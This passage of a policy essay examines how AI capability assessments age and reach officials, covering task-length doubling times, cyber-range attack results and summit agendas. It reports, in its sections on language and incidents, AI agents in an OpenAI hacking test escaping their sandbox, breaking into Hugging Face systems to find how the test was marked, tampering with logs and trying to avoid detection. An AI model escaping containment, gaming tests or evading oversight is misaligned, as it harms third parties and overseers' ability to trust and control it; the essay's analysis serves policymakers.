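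Other forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, projected that AI systems would solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems by the end of that August. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread with GPT-5's test results, a commenter pointed out that the best score that month was 75%. Another commenter read the scenario's accelerating curve as reaching four-hour tasks, at 80% success, by the end of 2025. Bengio and colleagues' figure for that year is 20 to 30 minutes. In late 2025, an official could fairly have concluded that the boldest forecasts were too fast, but a year later the more cautious projections looked wrong instead.

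### How fast a figure goes out of date

If a measure doubles every *d* months, a figure that is *L* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). After one doubling time, the figure is half the current value.

By December 2026, the half-hour figure from the February report was ten months old. If the figure doubles every seven months, it would have grown by a factor of 2^(10/7), or about 2.7, to 81 minutes. If it doubles every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 5.7, to 170 minutes.

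But the figure should be dated from the test, which came before the report, and that changes the answer a lot. According to tdo, GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks at 80% success in August 2025, and Bengio and colleagues also give 25 minutes for the most capable systems elsewhere in their report. Their half hour was therefore probably the same result, rounded up, and already six months old when the report came out.

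| Starting figure | Age in December 2026 | If it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, dated from the report | 10 months | 81 minutes | 170 minutes |
| 25 minutes, dated from the test | 16 months | 122 minutes | 400 minutes |

The latest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. Faisal's figure of a working week comes from press coverage of this update and has no success rate attached. If the rate is the commonly used 50%, the figure at 80% must be much lower. GPT-5's horizon at 50% was 137 minutes, about five and a half times its horizon at 80%. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour week at 50% corresponds to a little over seven hours at 80%.

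This conversion is rough because the ratio may have changed. Still, seven hours is slightly above the top of the range projected from the test date and more than twice the top of the range projected from the report's publication date. A briefer who updated the February figure from its publication date, even with the faster doubling time, would probably have understated to ministers what agents could do by more than half.

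Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) had already reported a sign of the faster pace in the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*. The 50% horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, which means it doubled at least every four and a half months. Four months later, the full report still based its projection on the long-run average, a doubling every seven months. A long-run average is less affected by flukes but slower to reflect a change of pace, so the report could have shown both curves.

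#### Why the trend may not hold

Testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In January METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. The November update added longer tasks, but these are even harder to time. International briefings are exposed to this problem because they rely on the same work. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's chart is a key reference for the Safety Report.

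*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tried about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than one doubling, or five to eight months of growth. A briefer can be fairly confident about how fast the horizon is growing, but should give its current length only as a rough estimate.

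There is also a statistical reason to expect slower growth. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty climbs steadily again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The February figure is at the end of this easy stretch. But METR's update found no slowdown, so developers must have more than made up for the added difficulty, unless the new tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests.

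A more serious limit is the kind of work the trend covers. Developers have made their largest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Doubling times go out of date too. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete at 80% reliability doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length grows 2.8 times at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. A briefer who used the older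 rate to update a year-old cyber figure would have got about half the right number. AISI has also found that its limits on computing power during a test affect how fast frontier models appear to improve, so results under different limits don't belong on the same curve.

### From the smallest network to the hardest in eight months

The formula does not help with pass-or-fail results. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, on a network with no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts,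 and succeeded in 3 of 10 on an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI spent five months designing and building its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

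AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

In May, a briefer could correctly have told ministers that AI sometimes managed to take over a small, poorly defended network. By December, the same statement would have badly understated the danger. An old number can be scaled up, but a claim that no model has solved a test becomes false as soon as one does. A briefer with little time before a meeting should first check the statements about what AI cannot do.

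Tests also become outdated while people build them. The Zero Energy range took five months to build. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so at that rate it would have about doubled before the range was ready. Running the test and publishing the results took much less time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, and published the results less than three weeks later.

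### Interim updates

An interim update is a short report issued between full assessments. Bengio justified the first Key Update by writing that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". It came out in October 2025, nine months after the first full report, and covered advances in capabilities and what they meant for several risks. It also reported that many people had adopted AI at work, but that overall figures for jobs and wages had hardly changed. A second Key Update in November covered technical safeguards and risk management.

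The first update seems to have had a lighter review than the full report. Like the full report, it lists a government-nominated advisory panel, but its acknowledgements list only five people who gave feedback and none of the companies or civil-society groups that review the full report. A lighter review is reasonable for a short text that mostly summarises published results, as long as officials know about it.

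The UN Panel's thematic brief on AI agents came out two months after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in and two days before the Security Council met in September 2026. The delay was worthwhile because it let the Panel use OpenAI's full technical account and METR's investigation. If the Panel had saved the subject for its 2027 report, diplomats would have gone into the September meeting without its assessment of the incident.

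Evaluators and government institutes also publish individual results as they get them. AISI put out at least five posts in October 2026, on subjects from biological models to one of its own incidents. METR adds new time horizons to its page when it has an estimate it trusts, but warns that the page is not a complete record of the most capable models. Few ministers will read these posts, and nobody weighs them against each other. They are more useful to a secretariat deciding whether its last assessment still holds.

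#### Speed against thorough review

The ageing formula implies that a three-month review leaves a capability figure too low by a factor of roughly 1.3 if the doubling time is seven months and 1.7 if it is four. According to ErnestScribbler's analysis, the horizons could be wrong by a larger factor, 2.3, even before any delay. If reviewers can catch errors of that size, a three-month delay is justified.

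A warning that someone can act on at once can go out before the longer review. If a tester finds that AI can break into a type of network that hospitals use, a one-page notice this week helps a hospital more than a reviewed chapter in the spring.

#### When to publish an interim update

With a fixed calendar alone, a secretariat would sometimes publish when little had changed and sometimes miss an important result by a week. It could also commit in advance to publishing an update whenever one of these happens:

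- A headline figure has aged by a factor of two, counted from the date of the test. At the rates the UN Panel cites, this takes four to seven months.
- An outside tester confirms that a model has done something that the last assessment described as beyond current systems.
- A new estimate of a doubling time differs by a third or more from the one in the last assessment.
- An incident shows that a risk known only from laboratory tests has occurred outside them.

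A new model with a higher score is not on the list, because the trend already predicts that. A company's announcement would not be enough until someone outside the company had examined it, but it would be a good reason to ask for access.

These rules would have justified updates in April 2026 after Mythos beat the first network, in late July after the Hugging Face disclosures, and in December after Zero Energy. A small staff could produce these if each ran to a few pages and reviewers had agreed beforehand to respond within two weeks. The staff should also correct the full report online, because officials will keep downloading it. Anyone who opened the February report in December would then have seen a dated note next to the half-hour figure.

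## Writing and presenting the update for officials

A secretariat has to fit its checked figures into the time an official will give them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is about 150 pages long, excluding references. It comes with an extended summary for policymakers, a three-page executive summary and a one-page list of key developments. Many ministers will get only a spoken briefing, perhaps a few minutes long. Each shorter version leaves out more of a finding's qualifications, sometimes dropping important ones before minor ones.

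### One finding at five lengths

Bengio and colleagues discuss biological and chemical weapons for seven pages but do not reach a firm answer on how much AI helps someone make them. AI does well on tests of relevant knowledge. For example, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Uplift studies measure AI's help more directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. One recent study found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Earlier studies found small effects or none, but they had few participants and tested models that are now out of date.

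Researchers often have to use harmless stand-in tasks, since a realistic test could break national security laws or weapons treaties. A beginner might also fail to get the equipment and materials or to carry out the procedures. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk. They don't name the publisher of the one study that found substantial help in the text, but they cite it with the same reference number as Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.

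The table shows successively shorter versions of the finding. The last row comes from the launch of the UN Panel's report, where Bengio mentioned the same risk.

| Version | What it includes | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Full section, seven pages | Test scores, conflicting uplift studies, practical barriers, limits of the tests | – |
| Box at the start of the section | The 94% result, "substantial uncertainty" about the real risk, companies' extra safeguards | The conflicting studies |
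| Executive summary, three sentences | AI can give expert-level instructions; companies added safeguards; the effect of practical barriers is hard to assess | The 94% result as well |
| One-page list, two sentences | Concern has grown; companies added safeguards | The practical barriers as well |
| Bengio's remarks, July 2026 | "companies are worried about bio-risks" | The reason for the worry as well |

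Every written version keeps the qualification that companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models might help novices. This is accurate, but a listener may hear "could not rule out" as "found". The executive summary also drops the word "meaningfully", which the box and the one-page list both put before "help" or "assist". Without that word the statement means very little, since a good library could also assist a novice.

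The disagreement between the studies disappears at the first cut, though it is probably what an official most needs to know. The executive summary uses 66 words on the subject. A version about 20 words shorter could keep the disagreement:

> AI systems answer many laboratory questions as well as experts do. In one recent study, published by a developer, they substantially helped people with harmless tasks chosen to resemble weapons work. Earlier studies found little or no effect. A beginner may still fail to obtain the materials or do the laboratory work.

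This leaves out the companies' safeguards, which show how cautious the companies were more than how large the danger is.

#### What happens when people talk about it

Presenting a claim aloud can change it as well as shorten it. On 20 February 2026, at a panel on the Safety Report, Bengio named the growing autonomy of AI agents as the change that deserved more attention. He said that agents "will work on a problem for you for hours, days" with passwords and internet access, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The report's figure of half an hour for programming tasks is how long a person would need to do them, whereas Bengio seems to have meant how long the software keeps running. A minister who read the report and heard Bengio could easily conclude that the experts disagreed, or that agents had improved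 enormously in a few weeks.

The summary Digital Watch printed above the transcript changed the claim again. It replaced Bengio's "will work", which may have been a forecast, with "can operate". He had called the way agents interact with each other "a bit concerning", and the summary dropped "a bit". Officials who missed the session are more likely to read the summary than an hour of transcript, so speakers should hand out the two or three sentences they most want quoted.

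Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, similarly changed the meaning of a finding in the UN Panel's report. It quoted the report as finding "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", but its opening sentence warned that there is no guarantee AI will remain under human control. An agent that deletes a file it was told to keep has violated an instruction, but nobody would say that people had lost control of AI.

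Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, also described more agreement than the report claims. At the launch, she called the report the "minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript, but the report claims only broad consensus.

### Informing a decision without recommending one

Both assessments follow the rule of being policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, so they inform decisions without recommending any. For example, Bengio and colleagues report a study that found only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, and note that restricting such tools could hamper medical research. They leave governments to choose between restricting the tools and supporting their development.

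The UN Panel's report makes no recommendations, and reporters at its launch repeatedly pressed for them. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the Panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted", and cited the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. Ressa said that the rule against recommendations makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Mila gives the same reason in its account of the launch.

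Twelve weeks later, Bengio called for licences and compulsory liability insurance in a speech to the Security Council. The rule doesn't forbid this, and he had told the reporters in July that he and Ressa were active in policy debates outside the Panel. But in the published speech, he doesn't mention the Panel or say that he was speaking for himself.

There are good reasons to keep presenting evidence separate from recommending policy. A computer scientist can measure how often agents break instructions, but has no special authority on whether reducing violations justifies a licence requirement that keeps small companies out of the market. A recommendation also makes it easier for its opponents to dismiss the finding behind it. The US government, for instance, rejects new global governance structures for AI, and its delegates could dispute any evidence presented with a proposal for one.

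A reporter from the news agency AFP gave the main argument for making recommendations. She said that the climate panel had spent decades describing the science without success, and that many of its experts had since begun telling governments what to do. Governments that ignored the findings could have ignored recommendations too, so her history doesn't show that recommendations would have worked better. But when the people who understand a danger best only describe it, they leave others to propose the remedies. This matters most to a small ministry that has no staff who can turn a finding into a draft law.

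The separation is also hard to maintain. Ressa told the reporters that the "most urgent governance shift" was from moderating content to changing how systems are built, and called this the strongest directional claim in the report. Most officials would take that as a recommendation. When another reporter asked what would fill the gaps in the evidence, Bengio said this was a request for a recommendation, then described the report's case for more investment in independent research.

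Bengio had suggested a way round this in February. Scientists, with economists and social scientists, would set out reasonable options, including doing nothing, and say what they expected each to do, and governments would then choose. This would help a small ministry more than a finding alone, and the Panel would not have to endorse any particular law. The experts would still have a lot of influence, because an option they left out would look unreasonable. They could limit that influence by inviting governments to submit options and assessing all of them in the same way.

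### What experiments with officials suggest

Researchers have tested how officials read evidence, though on subjects other than AI. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish local politicians, who saw user satisfaction figures for two providers of a public service and were asked which did better. When one provider was labelled public and the other private, the politicians' views on privatisation strongly affected whether they read the numbers correctly. The researchers expected more evidence to weaken this effect, but it made the effect stronger.

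For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. The participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw evaluation results and then estimated it again. They changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

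In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US federal officials how much various government programmes were worth. The officials valued bigger programmes more, but by much less than the difference in impact would justify. Toma and Bell tested two ways to correct this. Showing two programmes side by side made the officials' valuations about 60% more sensitive to impact, and converting each programme's features into a single comparable figure raised sensitivity by nearly 80%.

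This last result is the easiest to use in an AI briefing. A briefer can put the current time horizon next to the one from the previous meeting, at the same success rate. Money also works as a common unit. The median cost of breaking into a simulated company network that nobody was defending was $168. A security minister can compare that with the cost of an attack by people, but can't do much with a benchmark score.

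Vivalt and Coville's findings suggest that officials may ignore a margin of error printed after a number. If a seven-hour time horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, "between three and sixteen hours" is harder to overlook. The finding about officials' preference for good news is harder to apply, because a more capable model may be good news for an economics ministry and bad news for a security ministry.

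The Danish result is a reason not to pile up studies to persuade a sceptic. But the politicians had firm views on privatisation, and many officials don't yet have firm views on whether people could lose control of AI. These officials may be more open to evidence, or they may base their position on what they already think about regulation, the United States or China. The experiments don't show which. The participants also answered for themselves, whereas a diplomat may fully accept a finding and still read out instructions that someone in the capital wrote beforehand. And the questions about user satisfaction had right answers, which forecasts about AI in 2030 don't have yet.

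At the February panel, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, spoke about South-East Asia and said she wanted international work to start with dangers that officials already face. She said almost every policymaker she meets is upset about AI-generated images that harm people, and that a discussion that feels too theoretical may lose their attention. This is one minister's experience, but it's a good reason to open with a familiar harm before moving to an unfamiliar one. A ten-minute briefing that opens this way may run out of time before it reaches the unfamiliar harm.

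### The dispute over human-like and alarming language

Clément Delangue told the Security Council that human-like descriptions of AI stoke fear and that stories based on fear lead to poor decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). But his own statement, "We were attacked by AI," also describes AI as a human-like attacker and leaves out OpenAI, which had set up the test.

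Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, is more concerned about who escapes blame. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares official definitions of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", which it changed in 2023 to "explicit or implicit objectives". The EU's AI Act kept the revised wording in 2024 but specified that such systems are "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The UN Panel's 2026 definition mentions neither objectives nor design, and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act".

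The Panel also wrote that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. Salvaggio replies that a training method strengthened the habit and executives then released the product. His version is better for a regulator because it identifies two decisions that someone could have made differently. He takes as his model climate scientists, who keep reminding readers that human activity causes global warming.

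Salvaggio goes too far when he says that the Panel mistakes engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour. He argues that models did not learn to lie, and that developers gave them prompts that left lying available as a way to reach a goal. His article came out on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the break-in and before anyone outside OpenAI knew that its agents were behind it. OpenAI is responsible for the test, but hundreds of agents went beyond their instructions and nobody at the company designed the break-in. Saying only that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face would be as misleading as saying only that AI did. The OECD's phrase "implicit objectives" is similarly defensible, because training can produce a system that pursues something nobody specified.

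Alarming language is a separate problem from inaccuracy, because a sentence can be both frightening and accurate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council that AI could be a risk to all of humanity "if managed poorly". The headline on Borenstein's report mentioned the risk without the condition. The warnings had no obvious effect on the governments' positions. Britain's foreign secretary said that the companies were right and wanted a single set of global standards, while the White House science adviser said that such worries didn't justify new global structures. One meeting can't show much, since both officials probably brought prepared speeches, but this one gives briefers little reason to think that alarm will win over a reluctant government.

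It is usually possible to name the people responsible and still describe what the software did. Bengio told the Council that agents had broken out of containment "to cheat on assigned tasks" and had tried to avoid being caught. His sentence names no company and no test, and "cheat" suggests a motive. For the July incident, a briefing paper could say:

> In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with reduced safeguards. AI agents in the test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, looking for solutions or details of how OpenAI's software marked the test. METR, an outside evaluator, analysed OpenAI's logs and found small-scale tampering in about 7% of them.

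"Looking for" still attributes a purpose to the agents, but their written reasoning supports that. The paragraph is too long for a speech, where one sentence would be enough: "A test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards ended with its agents breaking into another company's systems." This is two words longer than Bengio's sentence and includes the name of the company that ran the test.

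## How an update reaches the agenda and what stops it

The host of an international meeting usually sets the agenda weeks or months ahead. An update that arrives later can change what delegates say, but it will rarely add a subject or move one up. Anyone who wants a finding to affect the agenda has to get it to the drafters before then, or wait for an event that makes them revise the agenda.

### Ways onto an agenda

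An update reaches the agenda most directly through the host's concept note, because whoever writes the note decides which parts of the update are relevant. According to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, South Korea justified its September 2025 Security Council debate by citing the spread of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code), AI that supports decisions, and weapons that use AI. It wanted states to find ways to "maximize the benefit of, and minimize the risk from" the technology, an aim broad enough to cover almost any finding.

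A year later, France made a narrower case, arguing that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council deals with threats to peace and has no general responsibility for technology, so France's argument gave it a reason to meet about a finding on AI capabilities.

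Drafters also copy existing categories, as China's did with the Safety Report's division of risks. They may do the same with definitions of an AI incident. Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated their definitions because incident reports collected by different methods are hard to compare. They also report efforts to make more use of the OECD's classification of incidents. Definitions are easier to negotiate than findings because a government can adopt one without agreeing with anyone about how dangerous AI is. Definitions still affect later agendas, because the statistics exclude events outside them.

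Officials who sit on expert panels can carry an update home. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of this in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and how to test claims. Uncertain governments turn to these experts, whose influence lasts if some of them take jobs in ministries. In the case Haas studied most closely, the Mediterranean countries whose marine scientists had established themselves in government took stronger measures against pollution.

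The Safety Report is well suited to this because advisers nominated by 29 countries read drafts before publication. An adviser who then helps write a ministry's summit position already knows the findings and the vocabulary. The report's categories appear in Chinese law, which fits Haas's account, and China nominates an adviser, but a drafter in Beijing could just as easily have taken them from the published report. Haas was also describing experts who largely agree. AI researchers agree that capabilities are growing quickly but disagree about how likely loss of control is, so an official can find a respected expert to support almost any position.

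An event can put a subject on the agenda faster than any of this. John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments take up a subject when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together. These opportunities are brief. Some follow a disaster, and others recur on a schedule, as budgets do.

Both kinds came together in September 2026. France held the Council's rotating presidency that month, when world leaders gather for the General Assembly. It had already shown interest in the subject. On 31 December 2025 it supported a joint statement on AI and international peace that Slovenia initiated and Denmark and Greece also backed, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The problem emerged that summer. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Stanciuc lists OpenAI's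 confirmation that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public store of program code, and Anthropic's report of four cases in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

The UN Panel's brief on AI agents did not put the subject before the Council, because France had already chosen the subject when the Panel published the brief on 21 September. On 14 September, a French diplomatic source was already expecting the meeting, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). The brief still came in time for ministers' speechwriters to use.

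The briefers proposed measures including licences, common testing standards and incident reports. There was enough political support for a meeting but not for a decision. The Security Council's president can arrange a briefing without a vote, whereas a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, and the United States, a permanent member, opposes new global rules for AI.

### Four summits and the updates before them

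Every AI summit opened soon after a new update on what AI can do and what might go wrong.

| Summit | The update and what it stressed | What the declaration put first | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | British paper on frontier AI: misuse, loss of control, harm to society | Safety risks at the frontier, which might be catastrophic | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
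| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim scientific report: misuse, malfunctions, systemic risks, and how much experts disagree | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, but China did not |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full Safety Report: the same three kinds of risk, with new evidence on weapons and cyberattacks | Wider access to AI and smaller digital divides | About 60 signatories, including China and India; the United States and Britain refused |
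| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second Safety Report: emerging risks at the frontier | Sharing AI resources more widely, then economic growth | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China |

At Bletchley Park the update and the declaration matched closely, but the British government was responsible for both. It announced in early September 2023 that the summit would deal with frontier AI, and published its paper on frontier capabilities and risks on 25 October, a week before delegates met. The paper therefore gave reasons for an agenda that already existed.

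The paper may still have influenced the declaration's wording. The declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the paper describes misuse in both. The paper also discusses how people might lose control of AI and notes that experts disagree about the danger. The declaration refers more mildly to "unintended issues of control", a phrase that twenty-eight governments could accept without deciding whether they believed in the danger.

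The interim report reached governments only days before the Seoul summit. The leaders' declaration placed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, so the agenda had begun to widen within six months. The ministers' statement stayed closer to the evidence on severe risks. It described what a dangerous model might do, such as evade human oversight or help someone obtain chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement.

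Under systemic risks, the first full Safety Report covered job losses, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration and environmental damage. The Paris statement took up all four. It also praised the earlier safety summits but included nothing specific on weapons or loss of control. Despite this overlap, the negotiators probably made little use of the report, because France had announced themes such as the future of work and AI in the public interest months before it came out.

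Britain said the Paris statement was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States gave no detailed reason for not signing, but its vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Adding the security passages Britain wanted would probably not have satisfied Vance.

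By the New Delhi summit, Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the Safety Report to emerging risks, while India had broadened the agenda to seven themes, one of which was safe and trusted AI. The United States signed the summit's declaration in the same month that the report came out without American backing. Signing committed it to little, since the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. Backing the report would have associated the US government with particular findings about American companies' products.

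### Why the themes widened while the evidence on risk grew

The evidence on risk was much firmer by New Delhi than at Bletchley, but frontier risks did not move up the agenda, because evidence alone does not set it. In 2023 the British paper had to rely largely on what future models might do. By February 2026 the Safety Report could cite tests in which AI agents found real software flaws, as well as companies' decisions to add safeguards against biological misuse.

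The hosts had other priorities, and each chose its summit's themes long before the scientists published. Britain built its summit around a subject on which it wanted to lead. France used its summit to attract investment and promote European AI companies. India approached AI as a very large country that mostly uses models built elsewhere.

The number of governments involved also grew, from 28 signatory countries at Bletchley to more than 80 at New Delhi. Most of the newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate and are more concerned about jobs, the price of computing power and whether models work in their languages. Signing a declaration that opened with loss of control would have meant putting a rich country's problem ahead of their own.

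American politics also changed. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration wanted to talk about opportunity, which gave hosts that hoped for an American signature a reason to play down safety. Four summits are too few to tell how much the agenda would have widened anyway.

Some of the safety work had moved to smaller settings. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and a group of governments agreed to connect their testing institutes. The institutes kept working between summits, so governments could still have been working on frontier risk even when a declaration contained little about it.

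Not all governments see adoption and safety as competing for space on an agenda. At New Delhi, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to aviation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. Singapore doesn't own Boeing or Airbus, but it couldn't run a busy airport without caring how safely others build and maintain aircraft. Teo said that countries that want wide adoption must be just as aware of the risks. She also warned that a badly targeted rule might give citizens a "false promise" of protection. Her argument suggests that presenting frontier findings under the themes a host has already chosen could get them onto a broad agenda. For example, a finding that AI agents break instructions belongs in a session on using AI in public services, because an agency that gives an agent its passwords needs to know about it.

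### The G7 at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and a month before the Hugging Face break-in. At a working lunch, they discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, France's Mistral AI and several start-ups. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented. France also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions.

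Child safety featured most strongly in the leaders' texts. One of the nine declarations called for a safer digital space for minors. Its commitments include building safety into products from the start, adapting AI systems to the user's age, and coordinating measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The leaders also want to move from separate national rules towards a common framework among advanced economies.

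This is because the harm is familiar to voters, many of the legislatures involved have already debated it, and leaders can support the measures without having a view about AI in 2030. A company would also look terrible if it objected in public. Very little of this applies to loss of control.

The leaders' silence on the Hiroshima AI Process is harder to explain. Its reporting framework, updated only a month earlier, is one of the G7's own ways of finding out how companies manage AI risks, and the leaders could have endorsed it in one sentence. Perhaps a government objected, or perhaps everyone regarded it as routine work for ministers. Either way, companies have less reason to report carefully through a process that the leaders do not mention.

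The talks at Évian covered incident sharing, along with supply chains and AI infrastructure. The July break-in, which became the best-known example of the subject, happened a month later. Incident sharing might well have made more progress if the summit had taken place in September, so briefers have reason to keep a short proposal ready for when an event creates demand for one.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

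The themes of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance were public before the UN Panel released its first report. A United Nations (2026) notice published on 15 June listed four: AI opportunities and implications; bridging AI divides; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights. The General Assembly had already named safe AI, capacity gaps and human rights as subjects when it created the Dialogue in August 2025. The Panel released its report on 1 July and presented it on 6 July, the Dialogue's opening day. Its findings could shape what people said under each theme, but had no influence on which themes were chosen.

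According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Guterres drew three main points from the report: AI is developing very fast, a few hold most of the power over it, and the falsehoods it helps to spread are persuasive. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, coordinated the preparations and so has an interest in showing that the event went well, but its account gives a fair idea of which findings speakers took up.

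Concentration got a lot of attention because it fitted the theme on divides. Speakers said that countries need long-term investment in education, research and institutions so that they can create and govern AI instead of only consuming it. Urvashi Aneja, who founded a research group in Goa, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides. Speakers also said that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reports. Such help usefully links capacity and safety, two subjects that often compete, because a country that learns to test models gains both.

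The speed of AI progress was not one of the meeting's themes. In ITU's account, it comes up mainly in remarks by Guterres and Yoshua Bengio, while the safety session dealt with safeguards that developers design without enough evidence or human oversight. The account doesn't mention the doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete, although that finding bears most directly on how soon governments need to act. Other speakers raised concerns they already had. Lacina Koné, who heads an alliance for digital development in Africa, said people want better jobs, health care and education, not better AI. A UN environment official raised energy and water.

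Guterres also used the meeting to set out his own priorities, which were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN meetings. Tanner and colleagues add that he proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. The Panel had deliberately made no recommendations, so the Secretary-General's proposals were the closest thing to a programme that delegates heard alongside the Panel's findings.

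The Dialogue produces a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a negotiated declaration. States therefore made no commitments, and none had to refuse to sign. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs said that building human rights into AI governance will take practical implementation, not only new declarations.

Participants at the private meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise were mildly positive. Several thought that the Panel's report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building, and more than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the global South to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. They also pointed out that the mandates don't match, because the Panel's members serve for three years but the Assembly has so far provided for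 only one more Dialogue.

The organisers could correct the order of events for that second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. If the Panel shared its main findings before the co-chairs settled the programme, its report could affect the themes as well as the speeches. The Panel would have to do this openly, because briefing the co-chairs, both ambassadors, in private would look like lobbying.

#### McNeil's objection

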